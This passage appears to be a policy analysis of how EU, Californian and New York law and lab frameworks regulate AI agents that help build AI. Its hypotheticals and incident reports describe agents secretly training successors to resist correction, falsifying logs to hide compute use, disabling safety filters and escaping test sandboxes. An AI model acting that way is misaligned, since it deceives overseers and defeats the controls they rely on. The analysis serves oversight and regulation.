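Annex III also lists safety components used to run critical digital infrastructure, which can include data centres and cloud services. The European Commission gives the example of an AI system that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre. Systems that predict network load or manage trouble tickets are outside the entry. If the lab extends its coding agent to cut power to overheating racks, the agent falls within the entry, as the fire alarm system does. It stays outside if it only schedules training jobs to save electricity, which is closer to predicting load.

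Under the European Commission's draft, whether the system is high-risk depends on its operator as well as its function. The operator must be one that a Member State has identified as a critical entity under the EU's directive on the resilience of essential services. A lab that trains models on a private cluster may not have that status, in which case even its fire alarm would fall outside this entry.

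Cooling is harder to classify. A system that adjusts the cooling only to lower the electricity bill has no protective purpose, so the draft would leave it out. Yet the amended Article 6(1b) counts any system whose failure would endanger health and safety, and a cooling failure in a hall full of chips might start a fire. Under the draft, authorities should consider whether a backup could prevent the harm, so an independent cut-off switch would help the lab's case. The Commission wrote the draft before the amendments were final, so it still has to explain how a test based on protective purpose fits with one based on the effects of failure.

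The draft also excludes systems that serve only cybersecurity. That probably includes software that detects or stops a model's escape from its sandbox, the closed environment where a lab tests it. Such software would then not be high-risk, although a fire alarm in the same data centre can be.

### A lab's model inside a hiring tool

If a recruitment company licenses the lab's general-purpose system and turns it into a tool that ranks job applicants, the tool is high-risk. Under Article 25, the recruitment company becomes the tool's provider because it gave the system a listed purpose. The lab is no longer the provider of that system, but under the European Union's amended text it must still supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider access for testing. The Omnibus introduced fines for failing to do so. The lab can avoid this duty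 by clearly specifying that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

The lab could also become the provider of a high-risk system through its marketing. If a company presents a system as suitable for almost any task and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission considers those uses part of the intended purpose, particularly when they are feasible and foreseeable. A disclaimer in the terms of service does not change this if the company's examples promote such uses.

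This reasoning may extend to documents that only staff see, since the intended purpose also depends on instructions for use and usage policies. If the lab offers its coding agent to every department for "any task", the personnel office could use it to screen job applications, and the lab would struggle to show that it had never intended this. A lab should list the uses it excludes in its internal policy.

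Helping to build the model does not make the coding agent or the training grader high-risk. The most relevant provision is Article 10, which requires providers to develop high-risk systems on training data that meets quality criteria. If the grader's scores formed part of that data, the recruitment company might have to ask the lab how the grader produced them. The reason would be the effect on job applicants, so the question would not come up if the same grader were used in the same way on a model that nobody uses for hiring.

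### What the high-risk label would have required

If Annex III named AI development, the lab would need, among other things, a risk management process before it first used the training grader on a model meant for release. The process would have to cover the grader's foreseeable effects on health, safety and fundamental rights, and the lab would have to repeat it throughout the grader's life. This would include considering what a model might learn from systematically wrong scores, and testing for it.

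The grader would also have to record events automatically. If the finished model turned out to bluff, investigators could use those records to trace which scores had rewarded bluffing and when. For human oversight, someone would have to be able to understand the grader's limits, override its scores and stop it. The lab might already do all this for its own reasons, but it has no high-risk duty to do so or to show an authority that it has.

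The conformity assessment would be less demanding than it sounds, because for most Annex III uses the provider carries it out itself. An outside body has a role mainly in biometrics. The lab would still have to compile technical documentation, declare in writing that the grader complies, and register it, so the authorities would at least learn that it existed.

After that, the lab would have to monitor the grader in use and report serious incidents. The reporting duty fits AI development poorly because the Act defines a serious incident by outcomes such as death, serious damage to property or a breach of fundamental rights law. A grader that gradually taught a model to deceive its users might cause no such outcome until long after the training run, and by then the connection to the grader would be hard to prove.

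Under the amended Article 75, the AI Office, the Commission's body for advanced AI, is solely responsible for supervising most AI systems whose provider also developed the general-purpose model inside them. It can inspect premises, question staff, order access to systems and impose fines. If the three example systems are within the Act's scope and run on the lab's own model, they come under the AI Office. But the office may open an investigation only if it reasonably suspects a breach of the Act, and the Act imposes few duties for systems that are not high-risk.

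### The lists in South Korea and Colorado

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Its equivalent of the high-risk class is "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights in areas the law lists. These include energy, drinking water, health care, nuclear facilities, transport, hiring, loan decisions, public services and the assessment of pupils. As in the EU, the list does not include AI development, though the South Korean government can add areas by decree. Like EU law, the Act also sets separate safety duties for systems trained with more than a set amount of computing power, whether or not they are used to build other AI.

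Colorado's AI law, as passed in 2024, is narrower. A system is high-risk if it makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a consumer. Such decisions affect access to, or the terms of, education, employment, lending, essential government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. The list does not include infrastructure. Lawmakers postponed the law in 2025 and debated larger changes, so anyone applying it should check the current version.

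The 2024 text does not cover the coding agent, the research agent or the training grader, because none of them makes a decision about a consumer. This is true even when the grader scores a model that a bank will later use to refuse loans, because the high-risk system in that case is the bank's.

### Why the lists leave out AI development

Most entries in these lists cover AI that helps an organisation decide something about a person, such as whether to hire, admit, insure or arrest them, and that may harm the person if it is wrong or biased. The European Commission applies this pattern strictly in its draft. A system that assesses the creditworthiness of individuals is high-risk, but one that assesses only companies is not, even though a wrong refusal can ruin a company too. Infrastructure entries instead cover systems whose malfunction directly causes physical harm.

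AI development fits neither pattern. When the coding agent introduces a flaw into training code, it isn't making a decision about an applicant or patient, and the flaw causes no immediate physical damage. Any harm comes later, through another system, and may be small for each person but affect millions of users. The provider of that later system may have duties if its use is on the list, but those duties begin with the finished product.

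This explains the omission, but legislators could still have listed AI development. They included systems intended to influence the outcome of elections in Annex III, even though the harm there is to the public as a whole and perhaps no single voter could show a loss.

There is little sign that legislators considered listing this use and decided against it. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, when AI systems did far less of the work of building other AI. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline of the law, records that the Parliament and the Council later added a chapter on general-purpose models. Legislators therefore addressed the most advanced AI through rules for the models, and did not extend the list of high-risk uses to cover how companies make them. They may have deliberately chosen to regulate AI development through models, or nobody may have raised the use as a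 separate question.

The 2026 amendments gave legislators another opportunity to add AI development to Annex III. By then AI was writing much of the leading labs' code. The Omnibus changed the bans, the definition of a safety component and several annexes, but not Annex III. In its compromise text, the Council of the European Union cited late technical standards, slow preparation by national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected as reasons for amending the high-risk rules. Legislators with those concerns were looking for duties to postpone or trim, so the fact that they didn't add AI development is weak evidence that they had rejected the idea. A vote against an amendment to add it would be much stronger evidence.

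## Applying the EU rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act's rules for general-purpose models with systemic risk apply whatever the model is used for. Unlike the Act's lists of high-risk uses, these rules and the official guide to them refer several times to AI that builds AI.

### How a model enters the class

A general-purpose model usually falls into the systemic-risk class under Article 51 of the *EU AI Act* (2024) because the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations belong there. The European Commission can also designate a model, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists.

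A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing the threshold, or of learning that it will. Labs reserve chips long before a large training run ends, so they usually know early that a model will pass. A provider that contests the presumption of systemic risk must convince the Commission that its model is an exception.

If a leading lab runs its research agent on a model from a new pretraining run, the model will almost certainly be classed as posing systemic risk under the compute presumption. Designation matters more for a smaller model that the lab has specialised for AI research. Some of the criteria in Annex XIII, such as autonomy and access to tools, would favour designating it. Others concern the number of business customers and registered users, and an in-house model has none. No criterion covers how much a model contributes to building other models.

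### What Article 55 requires

Article 55 requires the provider to evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its hardware against attack and theft.

The duty to assess and reduce risks matters most for AI development, because it covers risks from a model's development and use as well as its sale. If researchers rely on an agent and something goes wrong, the risk came from the model's use, even though no customer was involved.

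The risk still has to be systemic, meaning that it is specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the Union market, and can spread at scale through the products built on those models. A research agent that wastes a month of computing harms only the lab, but one that puts a hidden flaw into the training method for all the lab's later models could create a systemic risk, since the flaw would reach every product that uses them.

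The details are in the safety and security chapter of the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reprints it. The chairs of the drafting group assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to meet the systemic-risk duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies can comply with those duties in other ways.

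### Where the rules mention AI that builds AI

Recital 110 of the Act lists risks that deserve attention, including models copying themselves or training other models. The Code's drafters took the recital into account when they chose the risks that every signatory must assess.

Appendix 1.3 of the Code lists possible sources of systemic risk, including "capabilities to automate AI research and development" and the ability to self-replicate or self-improve. Pistillo reads the chapter as referring indirectly to internal use for AI research. But the listed sources, which also include the ability to process images and audio, are only factors to consider. Their inclusion does not oblige a company to set a threshold or run a particular test.

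Appendix 1.4 is stricter and lists four risks that signatories must always assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. AI development is relevant to loss of control, which means people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. The appendix lists "autonomously creating or improving AI models or AI systems" as one way this might happen.

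If the research agent secretly trains the next model to resist correction, that is a loss-of-control risk, for which the lab must already have defined measurable capability levels, including at least one that the model has not reached. If the agent instead does exactly what researchers ask, and the lab's progress triples while its tests and safeguards fall behind, nobody has lost control of a model. The lab must still consider whether the faster pace creates some other systemic risk, but it may conclude that it does not.

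Two other provisions matter for the example systems, although neither mentions AI research. Every signatory must keep a Safety and Security Framework, a general document describing how it manages systemic risk. Under Measure 1.3, the signatory must reassess the Framework if it changes how it develops models and could reasonably foresee that the change will make a model's risks unacceptable. Having agents run most experiments might be such a change.

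The Code also counts AI models among "insider threats", alongside disgruntled employees and spies. Signatories must protect their training runs against sabotage by a model, which is a concern when a coding agent edits training code. The listed safeguard is to check training data for tampering, which would miss a malicious change to the training code.

### The research agent in a Model Report

Before a signatory places a model with systemic risk on the market, it must prepare a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Suppose the lab has run its research agent on a new model for four months and now plans to sell that model in the Union. The right-hand column gives invented examples of what the lab might write in its report.

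| Part of the Code | What the report must contain | A possible entry |
|---|---|---|
| Measure 7.1 | How the model has been used and is expected to be used, including to develop, oversee or evaluate models | The model proposes training experiments and runs them within a fixed compute budget. Researchers choose the problems. Two of its methods are in the plan for our next model. |
| Measure 7.2 | Why the risks are acceptable, and when that reasoning would stop holding | A researcher approves each method before a full-scale run. Our reasoning would no longer hold if we dropped this step. |
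| Measure 7.3 | Test results, with at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation | Results and samples from tests of whether the model can do research unaided and whether it hides its actions. |
| Measure 7.3 | Techniques for developing the model further over the next six months, including the use of other AI | The agent will look for cheaper reinforcement learning methods. |
| Measure 7.5 | Developments that materially change the risk landscape | The agent found a scaling law (a link between training resources and performance) that suggests a new way to improve models. |

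The entry on use would also have to cover the coding agent and the training grader if they run on the same model. The grader should also appear in the report on any model it helps to train, because that report must describe the training method. Even a grader built on a small model outside the systemic-risk class should therefore get some mention there.

Measure 7.1 requires only "a description" of use, so a lab might write one sentence stating that staff use the model for research and engineering. The measure does not require the lab to disclose what share of experiments the agent runs or how often researchers overrule it.

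The AI Office receives the report without redactions, except those required by national security law. The report is due by the time the model goes on the market, but the Office can allow a company acting in good faith up to 15 more business days if the company immediately supplies an interim report. The interim report covers only Measures 7.2 and 7.5, so the account of how the model helped to build other models could arrive three weeks after release. The public gets at most a summary, which need not mention the research agent.

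If the model is among the lab's most capable on the market, the lab must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also update the report when a material change in how the model is used undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. Letting the agent start full-scale training runs without approval would probably be such a change.

The lab does not need the AI Office's permission to proceed. The Office can demand more documents under Article 91. If the documents are insufficient or the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92, either itself or through independent experts. Under Article 93, the Commission can then require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

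Withdrawing or recalling the model would take it away from customers but might leave the research agent running inside the lab. To change how the lab uses the agent, the Commission would probably have to order measures to reduce the risk, which it can do only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the Union.

### Signatories and enforcement since August 2026

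The Commission's first list of signatories, from August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, all of which accepted the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, and none of the large Chinese developers was on the list. Companies can join later, so the current list may differ.

The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. The Code's chairs had urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100.

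The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 providers received them, according to the Spanish technology blog TIC's en la Web in *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Mätzler writes that providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions about Article 55, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

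Two incidents that summer have dominated enforcement since. OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On 11 September a Commission spokesperson warned that the Commission could recall models "in extreme cases". Cornelißen (2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*) considers this threat new in connection with specific incidents.

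In October, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen disclosed requests for information about security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarises Euronews reporting, adds that the AI Office had found the two companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal proceedings could begin that month or in January (Faisal, 2026, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*). Two days later, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

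None of these steps is known to target the use of AI to build AI, although questions about monitoring could cover it. But the AI Office is following the subject. In November it presented the Act's advisory forum of outside stakeholders with a review of technological developments, whose topics included the automation of AI research (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

The pending cases could still affect the research agent, because both incidents happened during testing. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a test environment. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that legal experts doubt how far the Commission's powers extend. The companies could rely on the exclusion for testing before release. The Commission could answer that Article 55 expressly covers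 risks from development, and that a model attacking real companies has left the laboratory. If the Article 55 argument prevailed, a lab would find it harder to argue that its duties begin only when it releases a model.

### Whether the model rules make a new tier unnecessary

An opponent of adding AI development to the high-risk list can argue that the rules for general-purpose models already work better than a listing would. A lab cannot avoid them by describing its agent's purpose differently, and one report can cover all three example systems. That report goes to an office that can test the model, whereas a provider of a high-risk system would mostly assess itself.

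This argument is largely right for a model that a signatory sells in the Union. The Model Report should give the AI Office more useful information about the research agent than an entry in the high-risk database would. But the lab still has discretion over whether faster research counts as a systemic risk. A new tier could remove that discretion, although adding the automation of AI research to Appendix 1.4 would do much the same for signatories without amending the Act.

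The argument is weaker for companies that have not signed. They must comply with Article 55, but they have no standing commitment to describe how their models help to build others. The AI Office can request that information if it knows what to look for. If the Act listed helping to build other models as a high-risk use, the resulting obligations would bind every provider within its scope.

The rules are hardest to apply to models that a lab never releases. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that Model Reports are due when a model is placed on the market, and that the main document for internal systems is the much more general Framework. They add that providers decide for themselves which changes are material enough to require a new assessment.

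The size of this gap depends on recital 97. If the lab's engineers in Dublin use the research agent, the model behind it probably counts as placed on the market, and a Model Report is due even without a release. If only staff in California use the agent and its findings, the lab may owe no report on that model. The AI Office might then have the lab's Framework, with its estimate of when the lab's models will reach the next level of risk, and still not know that an agent has spent a year designing the lab's next model. It could find out when the next model goes on sale in the Union, because the Model Report must describe how the lab developed that model, but the agent's work would be finished by then. Adding AI development to Annex III would not solve this problem by itself, since the high-risk rules also apply only to systems with a link to the Union.

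## Applying the US laws on internal use of frontier models

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets duties specifically for the internal use of frontier models. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. A lab that uses its research agent only in California may have to send the state a risk summary every three months, even though it may not have to report the underlying model to the EU. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) explains that companies design their own risk management under the law and disclose the evidence for it, while public bodies have some means of checking. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with such a law.

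Whether SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply depends mainly on how much computing power was used to train a model and how large the company is. Neither law classifies AI by use.

### Who counts as a frontier developer

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or "initiated the training" of one, so the law can apply to a company from the day it starts a large training run. A frontier developer counts as a large frontier developer if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

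The compute threshold can exclude a very capable model. Most Claude models released in 2026 fell below it, according to Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). A company that has trained one model above the threshold is still a frontier developer, but its duties on internal use cover only "its frontier models". If the research agent runs on a model below the threshold, the lab doesn't have to assess that use, even if the agent is designing a frontier model. Compute the agent uses on small trial models probably doesn't count towards the next model's total either, because the statutory total includes only a model's own training and later modifications.

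The revenue threshold has a similar effect. A start-up could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and use its agents only for research. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a safety framework or send the state any summaries. It would still have to report serious incidents, but the civil penalties in SB 53 apply only to large developers.

The rest of this analysis covers the case where the lab is a large frontier developer and all three example systems run on an unreleased model above the threshold.

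### Assessing the risk from internal use

SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a frontier AI framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the developer assesses and manages "catastrophic risk resulting from the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The statute prescribes no particular test, so how demanding the duty is depends on the method the developer chooses and writes into its framework.

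A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's work with a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve a frontier model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act such as murder or theft; or "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

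The research agent fits this definition most easily, because an agent that can start training runs might evade control. If it does what researchers ask and only makes their work much faster, the lab has a catastrophic risk to assess only if it can foresee the faster progress leading to one of the listed events.

The coding agent could contribute to a catastrophe indirectly. If it disables the filter that keeps weapons research out of the training data, the finished model might later help someone make a nerve agent. The definition covers the developer's "use" of a frontier model as well as its deployment, so the lab's use of the coding agent could count as a contribution. It is less clear whether the lab should have foreseen the bug.

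The result for the training grader depends on what it rewards. A grader that teaches a model to hide its actions from staff could contribute to a loss of control. A grader that rewards confident medical errors could harm thousands of patients one at a time. SB 53 would not treat that as a catastrophic risk, because the harm does not come from a single incident and the model has done none of the three listed things.

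### Sending summaries to the state

Every three months, a large developer must send California's Office of Emergency Services "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk" from internal use. It can choose "another reasonable schedule" if it informs the office in writing. The statute doesn't specify what a summary must contain, so a lab might cover all three example systems in one paragraph.

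SB 53 exempts these summaries from the state's public records law and restricts access within the office to staff with "a specific need to know". No lab's summary from the first year of filings is publicly known, so outsiders have learned nothing from them about internal use.

The office's first annual report is due on 1 January 2027. It only has to cover critical safety incidents, in anonymised and aggregated form, so it could leave out the summaries. It might show how many incidents involved internal use, because the reporting form includes a question about this.

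SB 53 also requires a public transparency report when a developer deploys a new frontier model. "Deploy" means making the model available to a third party, so the lab can use its research agent internally for years without publishing a report. Giving an outside firm access to the model doesn't count as deployment if the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it.

### Reporting incidents

A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

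Most of the listed incidents involve harm that has already occurred. They include death or injury caused by the theft of model weights or by loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Developers must also report when a model deceives them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. But the deception must show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and it doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

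Suppose the research agent alters its logs to hide that it has exceeded its compute budget. The agent has deceived the lab to defeat monitoring, but the lab might report nothing because it concludes that the deception did not raise the risk of catastrophe.

SB 53 defines critical safety incidents narrowly. In 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, but breaking into another company's systems does not by itself meet the definition. In August, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law, which it had once opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). According to a California Assembly analysis, lawmakers had limited some incident categories to cases of actual harm before they passed the bill. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation.

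### Protecting whistleblowers

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain colleagues about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to each person who uses it, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.

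Many people who work with the example systems would not qualify for SB 53's whistleblower protections. An engineer who notices that the coding agent has switched off a safety check may have no formal responsibility for incidents. Freelancers who score training examples might be the first to see that the grader's scores are drifting, but the late amendments removed contractors from the protections. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports criticism of these changes. The criticism is fair about SB 53's own protections, but the law leaves intact other employees' rights under California's general whistleblower statute.

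SB 53's whistleblower rules cover more models than the rest of the law because they define catastrophic risk by reference to any foundation model, with no compute threshold. If the research agent runs on a model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, the lab does not have to send the state a summary of the risk, but the rules still protect a safety employee who reports a catastrophic danger from it.

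### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. She objected that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amendments, which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, brought the act close to SB 53. The final version takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

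The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, uses the same compute and revenue thresholds and definition of catastrophic risk as SB 53, and nearly the same list of subjects for the framework. The main differences are as follows.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Geographic limit | None in the text | Only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
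| Registration | None | Disclosure statement, renewed at least every two years |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the developer sets | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule that the state office accepts |
| Power to pass the summaries to other authorities | Not expressly given | Yes |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of having good reason to believe an incident has occurred |
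| Whistleblower rules | For covered employees | None |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

If the lab's unreleased model runs only in California, New York's law does not apply to it, even if the lab sells other models in New York. But if one engineer in Manhattan uses the coding agent, the model is arguably "operating in part" in New York. The words "in part" make this argument easier than the equivalent one about Dublin under the AI Act, although the location of the computers could still matter.

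Neither state's law has a separate category for AI development. If the coding agent and a chatbot that answers staff questions about holidays run on the same model, both laws apply to them in the same way. A lab could therefore send the state an accurate summary without mentioning that its agents are designing the next model, as long as the lab had not linked that work to a catastrophic risk in its assessment.

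### The gaps that Kwon and Casper found

In January 2026, Kwon and Casper compared how four frameworks treat internal use: the EU rules with their Code of Practice, SB 53, the RAISE Act, and the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. They found that all four have unclear scope, assess systems at fixed points even though the systems keep changing, and leave regulators unable to see what companies run internally.

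Under the federal bill, developers would have to give the government their code, training data and model weights on request, and could not deploy a system without complying. But the bill defines deployment as giving access "outside the custody of the developer", so the ban would not affect the coding agent, which never leaves the lab's custody.

Kwon and Casper mainly criticize the state laws for their use of the word "extensively". A framework must describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither state defines the phrase. Every engineer might use the coding agent for small edits, while six researchers use the research agent and consume half the lab's computing power. Which agent counts as extensively used would then depend on whether the phrase refers to the number of users or the amount of computing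 power.

In both statutes, the word "extensively" qualifies internal use only in the provision on reviewing assessments before a lab decides to deploy a model or use it internally. The duties to manage risk from internal use and to send summaries of risk assessments have no such qualifier, so a lab cannot avoid them by arguing that few people use the research agent. Neither law defines "internal use", and it is uncertain whether the term covers a model that staff are still testing.

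The research agent shows the problem of fixed assessments most clearly. Suppose the lab assesses it in January, when it can run only small experiments. In February, engineers train it further on the lab's own code, connect it to other agents and increase its compute budget. By March it can do far more than it could when the lab assessed it, but each change may have been too small to require a new disclosure under the lab's own criteria. The next quarterly summary could cover the changes, but the state would receive only the lab's conclusions, not the test results. Kwon and Casper find the same weakness in the EU's Code of Practice.

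The state laws require more frequent reports than the other frameworks. A shorter reporting interval would help only a little, because the lab would still decide what to assess.

Regulators would find the training grader especially hard to see. A product on sale attracts complaints, reviews and outside research, but the grader has no customers, and people outside the lab can observe its effects only in the behaviour of a model it helped to train. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site. They also describe a circular problem, in which regulators can demand details only if they already know which company and system to ask about.

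For the leading labs, the problem is mostly identifying their internal systems. Kwon and Casper criticise California for having no register of developers, but SB 53 requires every large developer to publish a framework and contact the state regularly, so those that comply identify themselves. New York's register will list companies, owners and contacts, but it won't show whether a company has a training grader. A register would be more useful for finding an obscure company that ignores the law, although such a company might not register either.

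### What has changed since January 2026

Parts of the comparison are now out of date. Kwon and Casper found no independent verification mechanism in California, but Governor Newsom has since signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations to assess AI models, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors. The state's own experts were still recommending mandatory outside oversight in November, which suggests that neither law requires a lab to have its internal systems checked.

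New York's Department of Financial Services now has broad power to make rules under the RAISE Act and could use that power to define "extensively". California has no equivalent process under way. SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to start annual reviews by 1 January 2027, but these cover only the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer.

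The European Commission's requests for information since August 2026 have reduced the information gap for the companies it questions, but the Commission still has to know which systems to ask about.

California may go further. On 18 November 2026 the state released recommendations for independent testing at every stage of development, power to shut down dangerous models, and authority to cap recursive self-improvement. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations also call for transparency about automated AI research. Requiring that transparency would bring the law closer to treating AI development as a category. The research agent would be an obvious subject for such disclosure. The cap would probably not apply to it, because the state describes recursive self-improvement as a model designing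 its successor "without human input", and people at the lab still choose the problems and approve the methods.

These are recommendations to the legislature and do not bind any lab. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation after taking office in January. Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026) reported on 7 December that Attorney General Rob Bonta and Senator Josh Becker had introduced a bill to limit how much of their computing the five fastest-moving labs can use for recursive self-improvement.

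### A federal law could displace the state laws

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft that would bar state laws on model development for three years and add federal duties for developers. A discussion draft invites comment and has no legal force. In November Newsom was still urging Congress to adopt California's framework, or at least to treat it as a minimum. Other federal bills would ban self-improving AI or require a license for it.

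If Congress passed a bar of this kind, SB 53 would by its own terms not apply where the bar pre-empted it. How much of SB 53 would survive depends on what counts as a law on model development. The lab is using its research agent to develop a model, so a court could treat the duty to assess that use as a rule about use or as a rule about model development. California's proposed cap on recursive self-improvement would be easier to challenge, because it would directly regulate how companies build models. A state law aimed specifically at AI development would therefore be more exposed to the federal bar than one aimed at internal use in general.

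### The White House Accord

The federal government has so far relied on voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026 President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.

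*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the accord's main commitments as internal controls, audits and board oversight. The use of AI to develop other AI is not listed among them. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that the six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose their auditors a month before they know what the auditors will check.

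The standards could still matter for the example systems. If they cover access to computing, an auditor might ask who can let the research agent start a full-scale training run, or whether anyone checks the grader's scores. A company that refused to answer would break a promise but not the law. However, SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. California's attorney general could therefore seek a penalty if a large developer publicly and falsely claimed that its auditors had checked the controls on its research agent, even though the audit was voluntary.

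## Testing a model against the companies' own thresholds for AI research

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each have a safety framework, a public document that lists dangerous abilities and describes what the company will do when a model acquires one. All three include AI research in the list. A company that finds nothing about its research agent in Annex III can therefore find something relevant in its own framework.

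The companies mostly apply these thresholds to models. If the coding agent, the research agent and the training grader run on the same model, one assessment covers all three.

The frameworks are largely voluntary. California's SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with the framework it publishes under that law. But Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) notes that the company addresses such laws in separate compliance documents, so breaching the policy would not automatically violate the law.

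### Five thresholds at three companies

The table covers the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, and version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026. A company can amend its framework at any time, so anyone assessing a new model should check for a later version.

| Threshold | What reaches it | What the company should then do |
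|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, High | A model that helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet its High standard of security |
| OpenAI, Critical | A superhuman research-scientist agent, or a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
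| Anthropic, automated R&D | Models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or a doubling of the pace of AI progress that is plausibly due to automation | Log and analyse all critical development work, test alignment systematically, publish the findings and have an outsider review them |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | A model whose use has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical pace | Protect the model's weights against well-resourced criminals and insiders |
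| Google DeepMind, automation | A model that could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at comparable cost | Protect the weights against most attacks by leading state hackers |

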